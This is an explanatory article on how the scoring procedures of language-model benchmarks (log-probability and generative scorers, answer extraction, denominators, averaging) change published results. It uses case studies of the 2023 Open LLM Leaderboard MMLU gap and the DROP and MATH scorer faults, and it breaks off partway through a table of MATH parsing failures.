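# Recording how AI evaluation results were scored

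## How a model's answers become a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that people use to compare AI systems. Software called a harness sends each question to a language model, collects the answer and marks it. The published score is the average of the marks, such as 75% on a general knowledge exam. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, researchers use them to track progress, and officials consult them when they consider new rules.

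A scorer is the procedure that turns a model's output into a mark for one question. Given a multiple-choice question, a language model may reply with a letter, a page of reasoning that mentions all four options, or nothing, so whoever builds the evaluation harness has to decide beforehand how to mark each kind of reply. Builders who decide differently can publish different scores for the same model on the same questions.

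In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who develop a popular open tool called the LM Evaluation Harness, call the underlying difficulty the Key Problem. The same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for telling whether two wordings mean the same thing are language models, which are the things being tested. An evaluator can get around this by narrowing the question until a machine can check the answer mechanically, by having a metric or another model grade the answer, or by paying experts to read the replies, though experts are slow and expensive and also make mistakes. Multiple choice is the most common way to narrow the question, and it seems easy to score.

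### The steps from question to number

The harness first puts the question in a prompt with instructions, any answer options, and sometimes a few solved examples. The model returns either text or a set of probabilities. If it returns text, an answer-extraction rule finds the final answer in it, and the scorer compares that answer with the correct one. A denominator rule then determines whether unreadable or missing answers count in the total, and an averaging rule combines the marks into a percentage.

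Evaluators have no standard way to do these steps, even for GPQA-Diamond, one of the simplest benchmarks, which has 198 science questions with four options each. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compared how four software libraries present these questions and found four different prompts. The default temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, was 0 in one library, 1 in another and 0.5 in the remaining two.

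### One question, scored from probabilities

An invented example is the question "What mainly causes ocean tides?" The options are A, Wind; B, The Moon's gravity; C, Earthquakes; and D, Ocean currents. The correct answer is B.

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each new token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Log-probability scoring uses these probabilities directly, without having the model write a reply. The harness takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

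The simplest version compares option letters. The prompt lists the four options and ends with "Answer:", and the harness looks up the probability of each letter as the next token. Suppose the model gives A 0.12, B 0.31, C 0.04 and D 0.08. The harness takes B as the model's answer because it has the highest probability of the four, and the model gets full marks if B is correct. The other 0.45 is spread over tokens such as "The" and doesn't affect the score.

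Scoring a model by the letter it chooses tests both its knowledge and its ability to match an answer to a letter, which some models lack. Biderman and colleagues scored GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model, on the easier half of ARC, a set of school science questions. It got 72.4% when they compared the full text of the answers and 26.5% when they compared letters, which is about what guessing would give. On the harder half of ARC, the stronger Mixtral-8x7B did better with letters, scoring 81.3% compared with 56.7% on full answers, so neither format is a neutral default. The prompts also differed, since the letter version has to show the options.

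To score full answers, the harness feeds the model the question followed by each option in turn and reads off how probable the model found the option's tokens. For a question $x$ and an answer $a$ made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$, the log-probability of the answer is the sum over its tokens:

$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Every term is zero or negative, so each extra token lowers the sum, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. The usual fix is to divide the sum by the answer's length, measured either in tokens ($m$) or in bytes, which in plain English text is the same as the number of characters. The example below uses made-up probabilities for the tides question, this time with a prompt that leaves out the options. The answer with the value closest to zero is chosen.

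| Option | Token probabilities | Summed | Per token | Per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wind | 0.15 | **−1.90** | −1.90 | −0.474 |
| B. The Moon's gravity | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 0.60 | −3.04 | **−0.76** | −0.169 |
| C. Earthquakes | 0.02 | −3.91 | −3.91 | −0.356 |
| D. Ocean currents | 0.20, 0.60 | −2.12 | −1.06 | **−0.151** |

All three columns use the same probabilities, but Wind scores highest by the sum, the Moon by the average per token, and Ocean currents by the average per byte. A good argument for dividing by bytes is that the per-token average depends on how the text is split into tokens, which varies between models. The LM Evaluation Harness reports the plain-sum version as "acc" and the per-byte version as "acc_norm", so a reader may not know which one was reported even when the harness is named.

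A further option is to ask how much the question raises the probability of each answer, by subtracting the answer's log-probability without the question:

$$\log P(a \mid x) - \log P(a)$$

If the model gives "The Moon's gravity" a probability of 0.0001 after a bare "Answer:" and 0.048 after the question, the question makes that answer 480 times more likely. If the probabilities after the bare "Answer:" are 0.01 for Wind, 0.002 for Earthquakes and 0.001 for Ocean currents, the question makes those answers 15, 10 and 120 times more likely, so B, "The Moon's gravity", wins again. EleutherAI, the research group behind the LM Evaluation Harness, notes that GPT-3's developers used this rule on only three benchmarks and gave no justification except that it improved performance.

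None of these rules counts the probability a model gives to wordings outside the list. If a model puts probability on "lunar gravity", option B doesn't receive it. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues use the pair "bath" and "bathtub" to illustrate the suspicion that this competition between wordings makes models look worse than they are. They report that getting a model to put more probability on the listed options does not always make it more accurate.

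### The same question, scored from a written reply

In generative scoring, the model writes a reply and the answer found in it is marked. Suppose the prompt includes a list of options and an instruction to finish with "ANSWER:" and a letter, and the model writes, "Wind (A) makes waves, but tides come from the Moon's pull, so B." A teacher would give this full marks, perhaps with a note that it didn't finish in the requested format.

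The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes a harness named Inspect. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* describes Inspect's built-in scorers, which cover most of what evaluators use.

An exact-match scorer usually standardizes capitals and spaces, then requires the whole reply to equal the reference answer. The reply above is not "B", so it scores zero. Exact match suits outputs of a word or a number, but even then someone has to decide whether "$18" and "18.0" count as "18".

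Pattern extraction searches the reply for text of a given form, typically using a regular expression, which is a compact notation for describing such forms. A strict pattern that accepts only a letter after "ANSWER:" finds nothing here, so Inspect marks the reply as incorrect, with a note that the format was invalid. A looser pattern that takes the first standalone capital letter finds A, which is wrong. If it takes the last one, it finds B.

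A keyword scorer marks a reply by checking whether it contains listed words or phrases. The reply passes if the listed word is "Moon" but fails if it is "gravity", because the model wrote "pull". The reply "The Moon has nothing to do with it" would also pass if the listed word were "Moon", so a keyword scorer measures word choice and only indirectly the claim being made.

Partial credit gives a mark between zero and full. One common form for short free-text answers is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply):

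$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The reply has 13 words, and the reference, "The Moon's gravity", has three, two of which appear in the reply. Precision is 2/13, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 0.25. Many scorers drop very common words before counting. Dropping "the" lowers this reply's F1 to 0.14.

The last kind is the model judge, a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, then decides whether the reply is right. Evaluators use it for open-ended answers because it can handle a reply that says "pull" where the reference answer says "gravity". It also brings back the Key Problem, since the judge can misread language just as the model it grades can. Scoring still involves pattern matching. According to UK AISI's documentation, Inspect's judge must by default write "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: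 I" for incorrect, and a regular expression then extracts the letter.

| Scorer | What it finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, letters | B | 1 |
| Log-probability, full answers, summed | Wind | 0 |
| Log-probability, full answers, per token | The Moon's gravity | 1 |
| Log-probability, full answers, per byte | Ocean currents | 0 |
| Log-probability, gain over no question | The Moon's gravity | 1 |
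| Exact match with "B" | A longer reply | 0 |
| Pattern, letter after "ANSWER:" | Nothing | 0 |
| Pattern, first lone capital | A | 0 |
| Pattern, last lone capital | B | 1 |
| Keyword "Moon" | Present | 1 |
| Keyword "gravity" | Absent | 0 |
| Partial credit, F1 | Two matching words | 0.25 |
| Model judge (assuming it reads well) | Same meaning | 1 |

Most of the scorers on the list suit some purpose. The strict pattern is reasonable if the model's output feeds another program that will break on free text, but a zero from that pattern doesn't show that the model can't answer questions about tides. Biderman and colleagues point out more generally that without the extraction code or the model's outputs, nobody can separate the model's compliance with the format from the correctness of its answers.

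### Who can see the probabilities

Every log-probability row in that table needs numbers that many companies do not release, as does perplexity, a related measure of how well a model predicts running text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and found that 23% return log-probabilities on request. Those endpoints return them for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position. According to O'Reilly, the technology publisher, Anthropic has never offered log-probabilities, OpenAI offers none for its GPT-5 models, and Google gives them for the top 20 tokens. Google may be withdrawing them too, though the evidence is a single user's post on its developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, which reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and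 3.6 Flash return none.

A list of 20 tokens is enough to compare option letters if it includes all four. Full-answer scoring needs the probability of words the model would not have written itself, which the list often lacks. Outside evaluators of closed models therefore mostly have to use generative scoring or, as Biderman and colleagues point out, trust the developer's own figure. A table that puts an open model's log-probability score next to a closed model's generative score compares two different measurements.

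Where log-probabilities are available, they can also vary between identical requests, as Chauvin and colleagues found when they repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025. On a close question, this variation could change which answer letter gets the highest probability.

### From marks to a percentage

UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* works through a run of four questions that produces one correct answer, one wrong answer, one crash in the scoring code and one judge's reply with no readable grade. If the run continues after the crash, Inspect reports 50% accuracy because it leaves the last two questions out of the total. A harness that counted all four would report 25%.

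Whether Inspect keeps a question in the total depends on which model's output it could not read. If the tested model writes something the pattern cannot match, the question stays in the total as a wrong answer. If the judge writes something unreadable, the question is dropped. That seems fair to the tested model, which should not lose marks for the judge's mistake, but a judge that often writes unreadable grades leaves the percentage based on fewer questions. Inspect records how many questions it scored and how many it could not, and a reader needs those counts next to the percentage. The counts can still miss unreadable grades. When Inspect asks each question twice and averages the results, a question with one correct result and one unreadable result gets full marks, and by default the summary shows no unscored questions.

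Epoch AI uses different denominator rules for different purposes. When it compared companies that host the same open models, it retried failed requests up to three times and scored the remaining errors as wrong answers, because it was also measuring reliability. On its public benchmarking hub, it clears errors before reporting a score, except in pathological cases. Both choices are sensible, but a reader who confused the two sets of scores would blame some models for their hosts' failures.

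The last step is to average the results. MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, covers 57 subjects of unequal size. Its overall score can be the average over all questions (the micro average, which the official script uses) or the average of the subject scores (the macro average). If a model correctly answers 90% of 900 questions in one subject and 50% of 100 in another, the micro average is 86% and the macro average is 70%. Biderman and colleagues say that the two averages differ by several percentage points on MMLU and that papers often omit which one they used.

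### Changing the scorer and changing the answers

When two scores for the same model disagree, evaluators can look for the cause by re-scoring or re-generation. Re-scoring applies a different scorer to the stored outputs. Re-generation produces new outputs after a change to the prompt or the model's settings. Only re-scoring isolates the scorer's effect, because both scorers grade identical outputs.

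Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, did both with one open model, Qwen3-8B, on the 1,319 school maths problems of a benchmark called GSM8K. For the re-scoring test, Verma stored a single set of replies and ran three extraction rules over it. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.37%. Taking the number after a marker of four hash signs gave 87.87%, because some replies had their final value elsewhere. A looser rule that matched phrases such as "answer is", or an equals sign, gave 54.59%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working. Since the replies were the same each time, the difference of nearly 36 percentage points between the highest and lowest scores came entirely from the extraction rules.

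In the re-generation test, Verma kept the extraction rule the same and changed the generation cap, the largest number of tokens the model may write. The score was 0.08% with a cap of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024. At 8 tokens, the harness cut off every reply before the model could finish, so the scorer was marking incomplete replies. This difference is far larger than any the extraction rules produced, but it doesn't measure the effect of scoring.

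A label does not always show why two scores differ. With the cap at 512 tokens, Verma reports a "strict" accuracy of 92.04% in the chapter on length and 87.87% for a strict rule in the chapter on extraction, on the same model and benchmark. A reader cannot tell from the word "strict" whether the rule, the prompt or something else differed.

Moving from log-probability to generative scoring falls between the two cases. The weights and questions can stay fixed, but stored text does not contain the probabilities of the options, so the harness has to run the model again, usually with a different prompt. Verma ran 1,000 MMLU questions through Qwen3-14B in four configurations. Two that let the model write scored 77.20% and 75.20%, and a conventional log-probability setup scored 75.80%. The fourth looked up the letters' probabilities at the start of a chat-style reply, where this model did not reliably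 put a letter, and scored 21.10%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The gap between chat-style log-probability scoring and written answers was 12.6 points on a Llama model and 1.6 on a Mistral one. Because the gap varies between models and Verma did not establish why, no fixed correction can convert one kind of score to the other.

Re-scoring is cheap if the model's outputs were saved. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes a command that can apply a new scorer or a different model judge to a stored log. By default, the command saves the new scores alongside the old ones. Biderman and colleagues recommend publishing outputs partly so that people who can't afford to run a large model can still recalculate its score, even after the company has withdrawn the model.

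Epoch AI agrees that the choice of judge can have a sizable effect on scores, but attributes the biggest differences to other causes. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, changing the scaffold (the program that gives the model its tools and runs it as an agent) moved results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. For open models, the choice of hosting company mattered most. On GPQA-Diamond, one model's average ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, which is within the noise for 198 questions. All of these factors change the replies being scored, so a gap between two published scores is weak evidence about the scorer until someone has re-scored the same replies.

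### Scoring provenance

Scoring provenance is the record of which scorer produced a result, including the scorer's version and settings. The names of the benchmark and harness do not provide this information. The *LM Evaluation Harness* documentation shows how to switch a task from multiple choice to written answers by adding a suffix to the task's name on the command line. For the tides question, a usable record would have to specify whether the scorer takes the first or last standalone capital letter as the answer, and what it does when there is none.

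How a test was scored is a separate question from who ran it, though people often treat the two as one. Biderman and colleagues complain that developers evaluate their own models, and there is good reason to prefer an outside evaluator with nothing to sell. But readers can't interpret even an outside group's score without its extraction rule, and a sceptic can recompute a developer's score if the developer releases its outputs and scoring code.

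Scoring provenance lets a reader work out what a score counted, which they need to know before arguing about what the score means. It does not establish whether the test measures the right thing. Even with every setting documented, a score on the tides question would show only that a model can pick the Moon from a list of four, not that it can predict high water at a harbour.

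## MMLU in 2023: one exam scored in three ways

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. It tested every model on the same four benchmarks, including MMLU, a knowledge exam covering 57 subjects. Users noticed that LLaMA-65B, the largest in a family of models Meta released that year, scored 48.8% on MMLU there, almost 15 points below the score in Meta's own paper.

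One user asked about the gap on the leaderboard's forum, in a thread titled *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*. Another user had run LLaMA through a different harness and got a result close to Meta's. According to one reply, the LLaMA paper mentioned custom prompts but didn't print them. The person who had implemented MMLU for the paper later joined the thread and posted the prompt format.

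Hugging Face's staff traced the difference to the code. Their leaderboard ran EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, while Meta's team had adapted the code that MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley released with the exam. The staff found a third implementation in Stanford's benchmark collection, HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the results of running all three on eight models.

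### Three ways to mark the same question

All three implementations put five solved examples before each question and end the prompt with "Answer:". They differ in what they do next.

The original Berkeley code compares only the probabilities of the four option letters. In Hugging Face's illustration, the most probable next token is "Zygote", which isn't one of the options, but the model still gets the mark because the correct letter is more probable than the other three.

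HELM lets the model write its answer and checks whether it wrote the correct letter. The model in the illustration would write "Zygote" and get no credit.

The January 2023 version of the EleutherAI harness compares the probabilities of full answers. According to Hugging Face, each answer consisted of the letter and its text, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch", and the harness summed the log-probabilities of the tokens, with an option to divide by length. Someone on the harness's side said instead in the forum thread that the target was the text alone, such as "4" for a maths question whose correct option was "B. 4". Hugging Face does not say whether the leaderboard divided by length.

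| Model | Original (%) | HELM (%) | Harness, January 2023 (%) | Harness minus original (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 | −14.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 | −12.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 | −3.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 | −9.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 | −0.9 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 | +7.1 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 | +7.1 |
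| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 | +9.6 |

Falcon-40B, a model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, led LLaMA-65B by 3.9 points under the harness but trailed it by 7.8 points under the original code and by 6.6 under HELM. Someone choosing an open model by its MMLU score would have picked Falcon based on the leaderboard's harness scores and LLaMA based on either of the other two sets.

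The harness had the opposite effect at the bottom of the table, where it raised scores. Under the original code, three models scored within two points of the 25% expected from guessing. Under the harness, they scored between 33% and 35%. Falcon-7B went from last place to fifth, ahead of LLaMA-7B. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 38.2 points to 19.4.

Changing the scoring procedure shifted models' scores by amounts ranging from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 9.6. One commenter in the forum thread had argued that the absolute numbers hardly mattered, since every model got the same treatment and the relative order would survive. The poster from the harness's side agreed that the choice of procedure shouldn't matter, and added that if it did, that would discredit the benchmarks. The commenter's argument is a reasonable defence of any fixed procedure, but it assumes that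 the procedure shifts every model's score by about the same amount, which didn't happen here.

Hugging Face called the gap between LLaMA-65B's scores a "30% difference", which is easy to misread. The scores, 48.8% and 63.7%, differ by 14.9 percentage points, which is 30.5% of the lower score or 23.4% of the higher one.

The staff also considered adopting the implementation with the highest average across all the models, which they said would be the original. By their own figures it would be HELM, at 42.6% against 42.3% for the original. A difference that small depends on which eight models were in the table, so it's a poor basis for choosing a scorer.

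### How much of the gap came from the scorer

The three implementations also used different prompts, so switching between them changed the model's input as well as the scoring rule. The original implementation's prompt began with a line naming the subject of the questions. HELM kept that line, with an extra space, and added "Question:" before the question. The harness dropped the line and added "Question:" before the question and "Choices:" before the options.

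The table contains some evidence that the scoring rule wasn't the only cause of the differences. With identical prompts and letter tokens, HELM could never give a higher score than the original code, because a letter that is the most probable token overall must also be the most probable of the four letters. Yet Falcon-7B scored 2.4 points higher under HELM, and Falcon-40B 1.3 points higher. Something other than the rule, perhaps the prompt, must account for at least those amounts. They are small next to 14.8 points, but HELM's prompt is also closer to the original than the harness's is.

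Hugging Face mentioned that the order of the five solved examples can vary but didn't investigate it. Verma later gave Qwen3-8B the same 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five examples in five different orders, and accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. This test covered only one model and five of the 120 possible orders, so it can't be used to estimate the effect on LLaMA, but it shows that the effect could be large.

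A software fault also affected some scores. In the forum thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user reported that the leaderboard's version of the harness had a tokenisation problem, and that a later version raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by around five points on average. The problem was in how the harness encoded the prompt and the answer that followed it. Hugging Face's staff later explained that LLaMA models treat white-space tokens differently from other models, so the earlier harness had scored them too low.

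*Score gap in arc challenge*, a thread started by wonhosong, gives an example of how much scores could differ. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA-based model had 58.3% on the leaderboard for ARC-Challenge, the harder half of the school science benchmark, while its developers got 65.19% with a newer version of the harness. The staff got 64.9% when they re-ran it.

If LLaMA-65B lost a similar amount on MMLU, the fault could explain all of Falcon-40B's 3.9-point lead. It is unclear whether it did, because the user did not say if the five points referred to MMLU alone, and Hugging Face's table has no run with the fault repaired and the January scoring rule left in place. The table shows that scores from the two complete setups differed by 14.8 points, but not that the whole difference came from the choice between letters and full answers.

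### Repairing the harness

A contributor named ollmer rewrote the harness's MMLU task to follow the original code. With the new version, LLaMA-13B scored 46.9%, the same as Meta's figure, and LLaMA-7B scored 32.2%, compared with a published 35.1%. Another user got 63.7% for LLaMA-65B with the updated harness. The match with Meta's number shows that the old setup caused the disagreement, but not which part of the setup was responsible, because the rewrite changed both the prompt and the scorer.

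Hugging Face then re-ran MMLU for the whole leaderboard, as staff confirmed in the thread *Interesting stats*. In July it did a second round of re-runs, for LLaMA-based models, because of the white-space problem. Meta released Llama 2 around the same time, and users suspected favouritism when they saw the older models disappear while Llama 2 went up. In *Where did all of the Llama-1-65b fine tunings go???*, one of them complained that nobody could tell which scores were accurate or when they dated from, and asked for a column with the date of each evaluation.

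The staff declined because, they said, all the models had now been through the same version of the harness. That works as long as no results from an older version remain, and a date or version number beside each score would have let users check. In the same thread, staff agreed to add a column for the type of weights each model used. Some WizardLM models had averaged an implausible 31.6% because the people submitting them had declared the wrong type, so the leaderboard had loaded them incorrectly.

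### The same disagreement in 2024

*Beyond Metrics* (Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues, 2024) provided a cleaner test of the scoring rule. It compared the EleutherAI harness with OpenCompass, another open evaluation framework, using standardised prompts with no solved examples. OpenCompass compares option letters, while the harness compares full answers, which the researchers scored separately by the plain sum, per token and per byte. Their MMLU scores were as follows.

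| Model | Letters (%) | Full answer, summed (%) | Full answer, per token (%) | Full answer, per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 58.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| Llama2-7B | 42.6 | 38.2 | 37.7 | 36.5 |
| Llama2-13B | 53.1 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 47.1 |
| Llama2-70B | 66.5 | 65.8 | 62.8 | 61.4 |

The last three columns can be calculated from the same token probabilities, so arithmetic alone explains the 5.7 points that Mistral-7B loses between the plain sum and the per-byte version. The gap between letters and the plain sum runs from 0.7 points for the largest model to 4.4 for the smallest. The widest spread in the table, Mistral's 9.3 points, is much smaller than LLaMA-65B's loss in 2023. The comparison is loose because the models differ and the 2023 runs used five examples, but it makes other causes, such as the tokenisation fault and the prompt, look more important.

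The four models ranked in the same order on MMLU under every rule, but their order changed on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. There, Mistral-7B beat Llama2-70B by 3.4 points when scored on letters and lost to it by 11.4 when scored on summed full answers. Dividing by length doesn't have a consistent effect either. The per-byte version lowered all four models' scores on MMLU and raised all four by about 19 points on HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the most sensible continuation of a passage.

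Work at the Allen Institute for AI helps explain why the weakest models did better on full answers in 2023. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) proposed a standard way to run ten multiple-choice benchmarks and tested 15 models on both letters and full answers. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models scored close to chance when they had to choose a letter, but better than chance on full answers. Llama3-70B did much better with letters, scoring 93.7% against 69.0% on full answers.

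The researchers also followed one model, OLMo-1.7-7B, through its training. Its letter score on MMLU stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its full-answer score was already above chance. Not having learned to answer by letter probably explains the results of Falcon-7B and GPT-NeoX-20B only in part, because OLMES leaves the options out of the full-answer prompt and the 2023 harness included them.

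OLMES tests each model with both answer letters and full answers, and keeps the higher score. This gives weak models a usable result without lowering the scores of strong ones, but it puts two kinds of measurement in one column. On MMLU, StableLM2-1.6B scores 40.4% with letters and OLMo-7B scores 40.5% with full answers, so the two models look tied but may not be. Gu and colleagues mark every letter score with a dagger, so readers can at least see which format produced each score.

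Published results often omitted the scoring method. Meta reported 78.6% for Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge with 25 examples, while the Open LLM Leaderboard listed about 60% for the same model under the same benchmark name and number of examples. Meta had scored answer letters, and the leaderboard had scored full answers. Llama3-8B was about level with the older Llama2-13B on the leaderboard but 11 points ahead of it in Meta's figures.

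Hugging Face produced another mismatch that year. In the thread *MMLU doesn't match on lm-evaluation-harness*, yixinsong asked why a 1.7-billion-parameter model from one of the company's research teams got a different MMLU score in the EleutherAI harness. The team replied that it had compared entire answers instead of single letters, which was a sensible choice for such a small model. By then the harness was comparing letters, so each side was using the method the other had used in 2023.

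HELM's developers instead moved towards written answers. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang explain that many companies' interfaces no longer provided token probabilities, so HELM's 2024 leaderboard had each model write the letter of its answer. They ran 25 models on all 57 subjects, published every prompt and prediction, and compared their scores with those reported by the models' developers. The largest difference was 5.0 points, for Claude 2.1, which scored 73.5% against a reported 78.5%.

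All eight closed models in their table scored lower than their developers had reported, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. Of the 17 open models, 16 scored within two points of the reported figure. Gu and colleagues read HELM's figures as a sign of some overestimation by the companies. But companies used their own prompts and sometimes tested internal versions that outsiders couldn't get, so the gap has several possible causes besides the scorer.

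Keeping the procedure uniform was also difficult. Claude 3 answered in complete sentences when HELM's scorer expected a letter, so Mai and Liang had to add the instruction "Answer with only a single letter." Without it, a capable model would have lost marks for the format of its answers.

### One model at 77% and 21%

In 2026, the same kind of mismatch could still produce a much larger gap. Verma ran Qwen3-14B on MMLU in four configurations, which differed as follows.

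| Prompt | How the answer was read | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat format, no examples | From the written reply | 77.2 |
| Chat format, five examples | From the written reply | 75.2 |
| Plain text, five examples | From the options' probabilities | 75.8 |
| Chat format | From the letters' probabilities at the first position | 21.1 |

The first three results are within two points of each other. The third and fourth differ by 54.7 points even though both use log-probability scoring, so labeling them "log-probability" would not have warned readers of the gap.

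The fourth configuration failed because its scorer checked for the answer in the wrong position. A plain-text prompt ends with "Answer:", so a letter is the natural next token. A chat format wraps the question in markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply, so the next token begins a new reply and might be "The", a line break or the start of some reasoning. The letter may come later, after the position the scorer checks.

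The scorer picks the most probable of the four letters, even if the model was almost certain to write something else. For example, if "The" has a probability of 0.95 and the four letters have a combined probability of 0.001, the scorer still treats the most probable letter as the model's answer and raises no error.

A score of 21.1% on 1,000 questions is lower than guessing would usually produce. The model may have consistently given the same letter the highest probability at that position, which would put its score close to the share of questions with that letter as the answer. Verma did not test this. The explanations suggested in the book include how the model tokenises letters and how its later training affected the probabilities, but both remain hypotheses.

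A low score alone doesn't show whether a model lacked the knowledge or a fault like this lowered its result. GPT-NeoX-20B's 26.2% in 2023 is consistent with a model that couldn't handle the letter format, while Qwen3-14B's 21.1% came from a model that could answer three-quarters of the questions. Pimentel and colleagues report a result that may resemble Qwen3-14B's. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Llama2-70B got 25.1% when scored by letters and 50.8% when scored by summed full answers. The other three models got between 22% and 25% by letters. The researchers do not explain why.

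Verma recommends checking a small sample by hand before a full run, to see whether the expected letter appears at the position being scored. This takes a few minutes for an open model. Readers of a finished leaderboard can make the same check only if the evaluator has published the prompts and outputs.

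## Leaderboards changed by how answers were read from text

When a model writes out its answer, the harness has to find the answer in the text and check whether it matches the reference. It no longer has to assume where in the reply the letter will appear; a wrong assumption about this gave Qwen3-14B its 21.1% score. Errors in extraction or matching distorted Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 and again in 2025, and a Taiwanese leaderboard in 2026.

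### DROP: correct numbers that scored zero

DROP is a reading test that gives a model a Wikipedia passage and asks a question that requires counting, sorting or arithmetic, such as how long the longest scoring play in a football game was. Hugging Face added DROP to its leaderboard in 2023, and within three weeks staff noticed that most models scored below 10 out of 100, including many that did well on the other benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* traces the low scores to two rules that made each other's effects worse.

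The main metric was F1, the partial-credit score based on shared words. *DROP* (2019), the paper that introduced the test, sets F1 to zero if the numbers don't match, whatever the other words are. That is sensible for a test of arithmetic, where "12 yards" is wrong if the answer is "13 yards". But 66.1% of the answers in the training set are numbers, so a scorer that fails to recognise numbers will go wrong on most of the test.

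Before comparing two texts, the scorer normalises them by removing differences that shouldn't matter, such as those in punctuation. In Hugging Face's example, the correct answer is 10. The model wrote "10", then two line breaks, then "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360".

1. It split the text at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars. Line breaks were not on the list, so "10" and "Passage:" stayed together as one piece.
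2. It removed the colon.
3. It converted every piece that was a number to a standard decimal form. The reference became "10.0". The piece containing both "10" and "Passage" was not a number, so the scorer left it alone.
4. It cleaned up the remaining white space, which finally separated "10" from "passage", too late for the conversion.

The reply now contained "10" and the reference "10.0". They had no word in common, so a correct answer got an F1 of zero.

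The reply above contained a second passage because the stop rule let the model write until the first full stop. The prompt contained solved examples, and a model that had picked up their pattern would answer the question and then start inventing the next passage. Even with the normalisation repaired, the reply would have had seven different words, only one of them correct, for a precision of 1/7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of at most 0.25. Good models that wrote long replies therefore scored lower than worse models that wrote short ones. The harness also treated the decimal point as a full stop and cut "12.25" down to "12", so no model got a decimal answer right.

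The systems in the 2019 paper couldn't have had this problem, because they stopped after picking out a stretch of text or calculating a number. The scoring code suited those systems. Four years later, the LM Evaluation Harness followed that code closely to score models that keep writing after giving an answer.

Hugging Face staff cut each stored reply at its first line break and recalculated F1, and the new scores agreed well with the models' results on other benchmarks. But re-scoring can't restore digits that are missing because the harness stopped generation too early. In 10% of cases, the reference answer was a decimal and the reply had the right digits up to the decimal point. Of the other replies, 40% ended in a number that the stop rule might have cut short. Hugging Face concluded that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples. The last full update of the leaderboard had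 taken eight years of GPU time, much of it spent on DROP, and a correct version of the scorer didn't exist yet, so Hugging Face removed the benchmark.

DROP is still in use, but different harnesses score it differently under the same name. Inspect Evals' *DROP*, a version for UK AISI's harness, reports plain accuracy. EvalScope, another harness, prompts the model to write "Answer:" before its answer and uses F1 as the main metric. The official scorer also remains sensitive to wording. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) took answers with full marks and changed only the spelling or the date or time format. Exact match fell from 100% to 33.3%, and F1 from 100 to 77.2. They chose answers that could be changed this way, and the sample was small (the 95% interval for the fall in exact match is 36 to 92 points), so the result is weak evidence of how much this sensitivity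 lowers an ordinary DROP score.

### MATH: correct expressions that the parser rejected

The leaderboard's next version included MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult school and university problems. The prompt had five solved examples, each ending with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The scorer looked for this sentence, used SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to convert the answer in it to a symbolic expression, and compared the result with the reference answer.

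Correct answers failed at all three steps, as examples from Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) show.

| Step | What the model wrote | What the old scorer did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer | "So it's 1/9" | Found no answer |
| Finding the answer | "Concluding he has", then a 5 in a LaTeX box | Found no answer |
| Converting it | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | Kept only the 0 |
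| Converting it | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | Failed on the interval |
| Converting it | 100% | Failed on the percent sign |
| Comparing it | 0.333333, for 1/3 | Judged them unequal |
| Comparing it | k = 1, for 1 | Judged them unequal |
| Comparing it | {1} ∪ {1, 4}, for {1, 4} | Judged them unequal |

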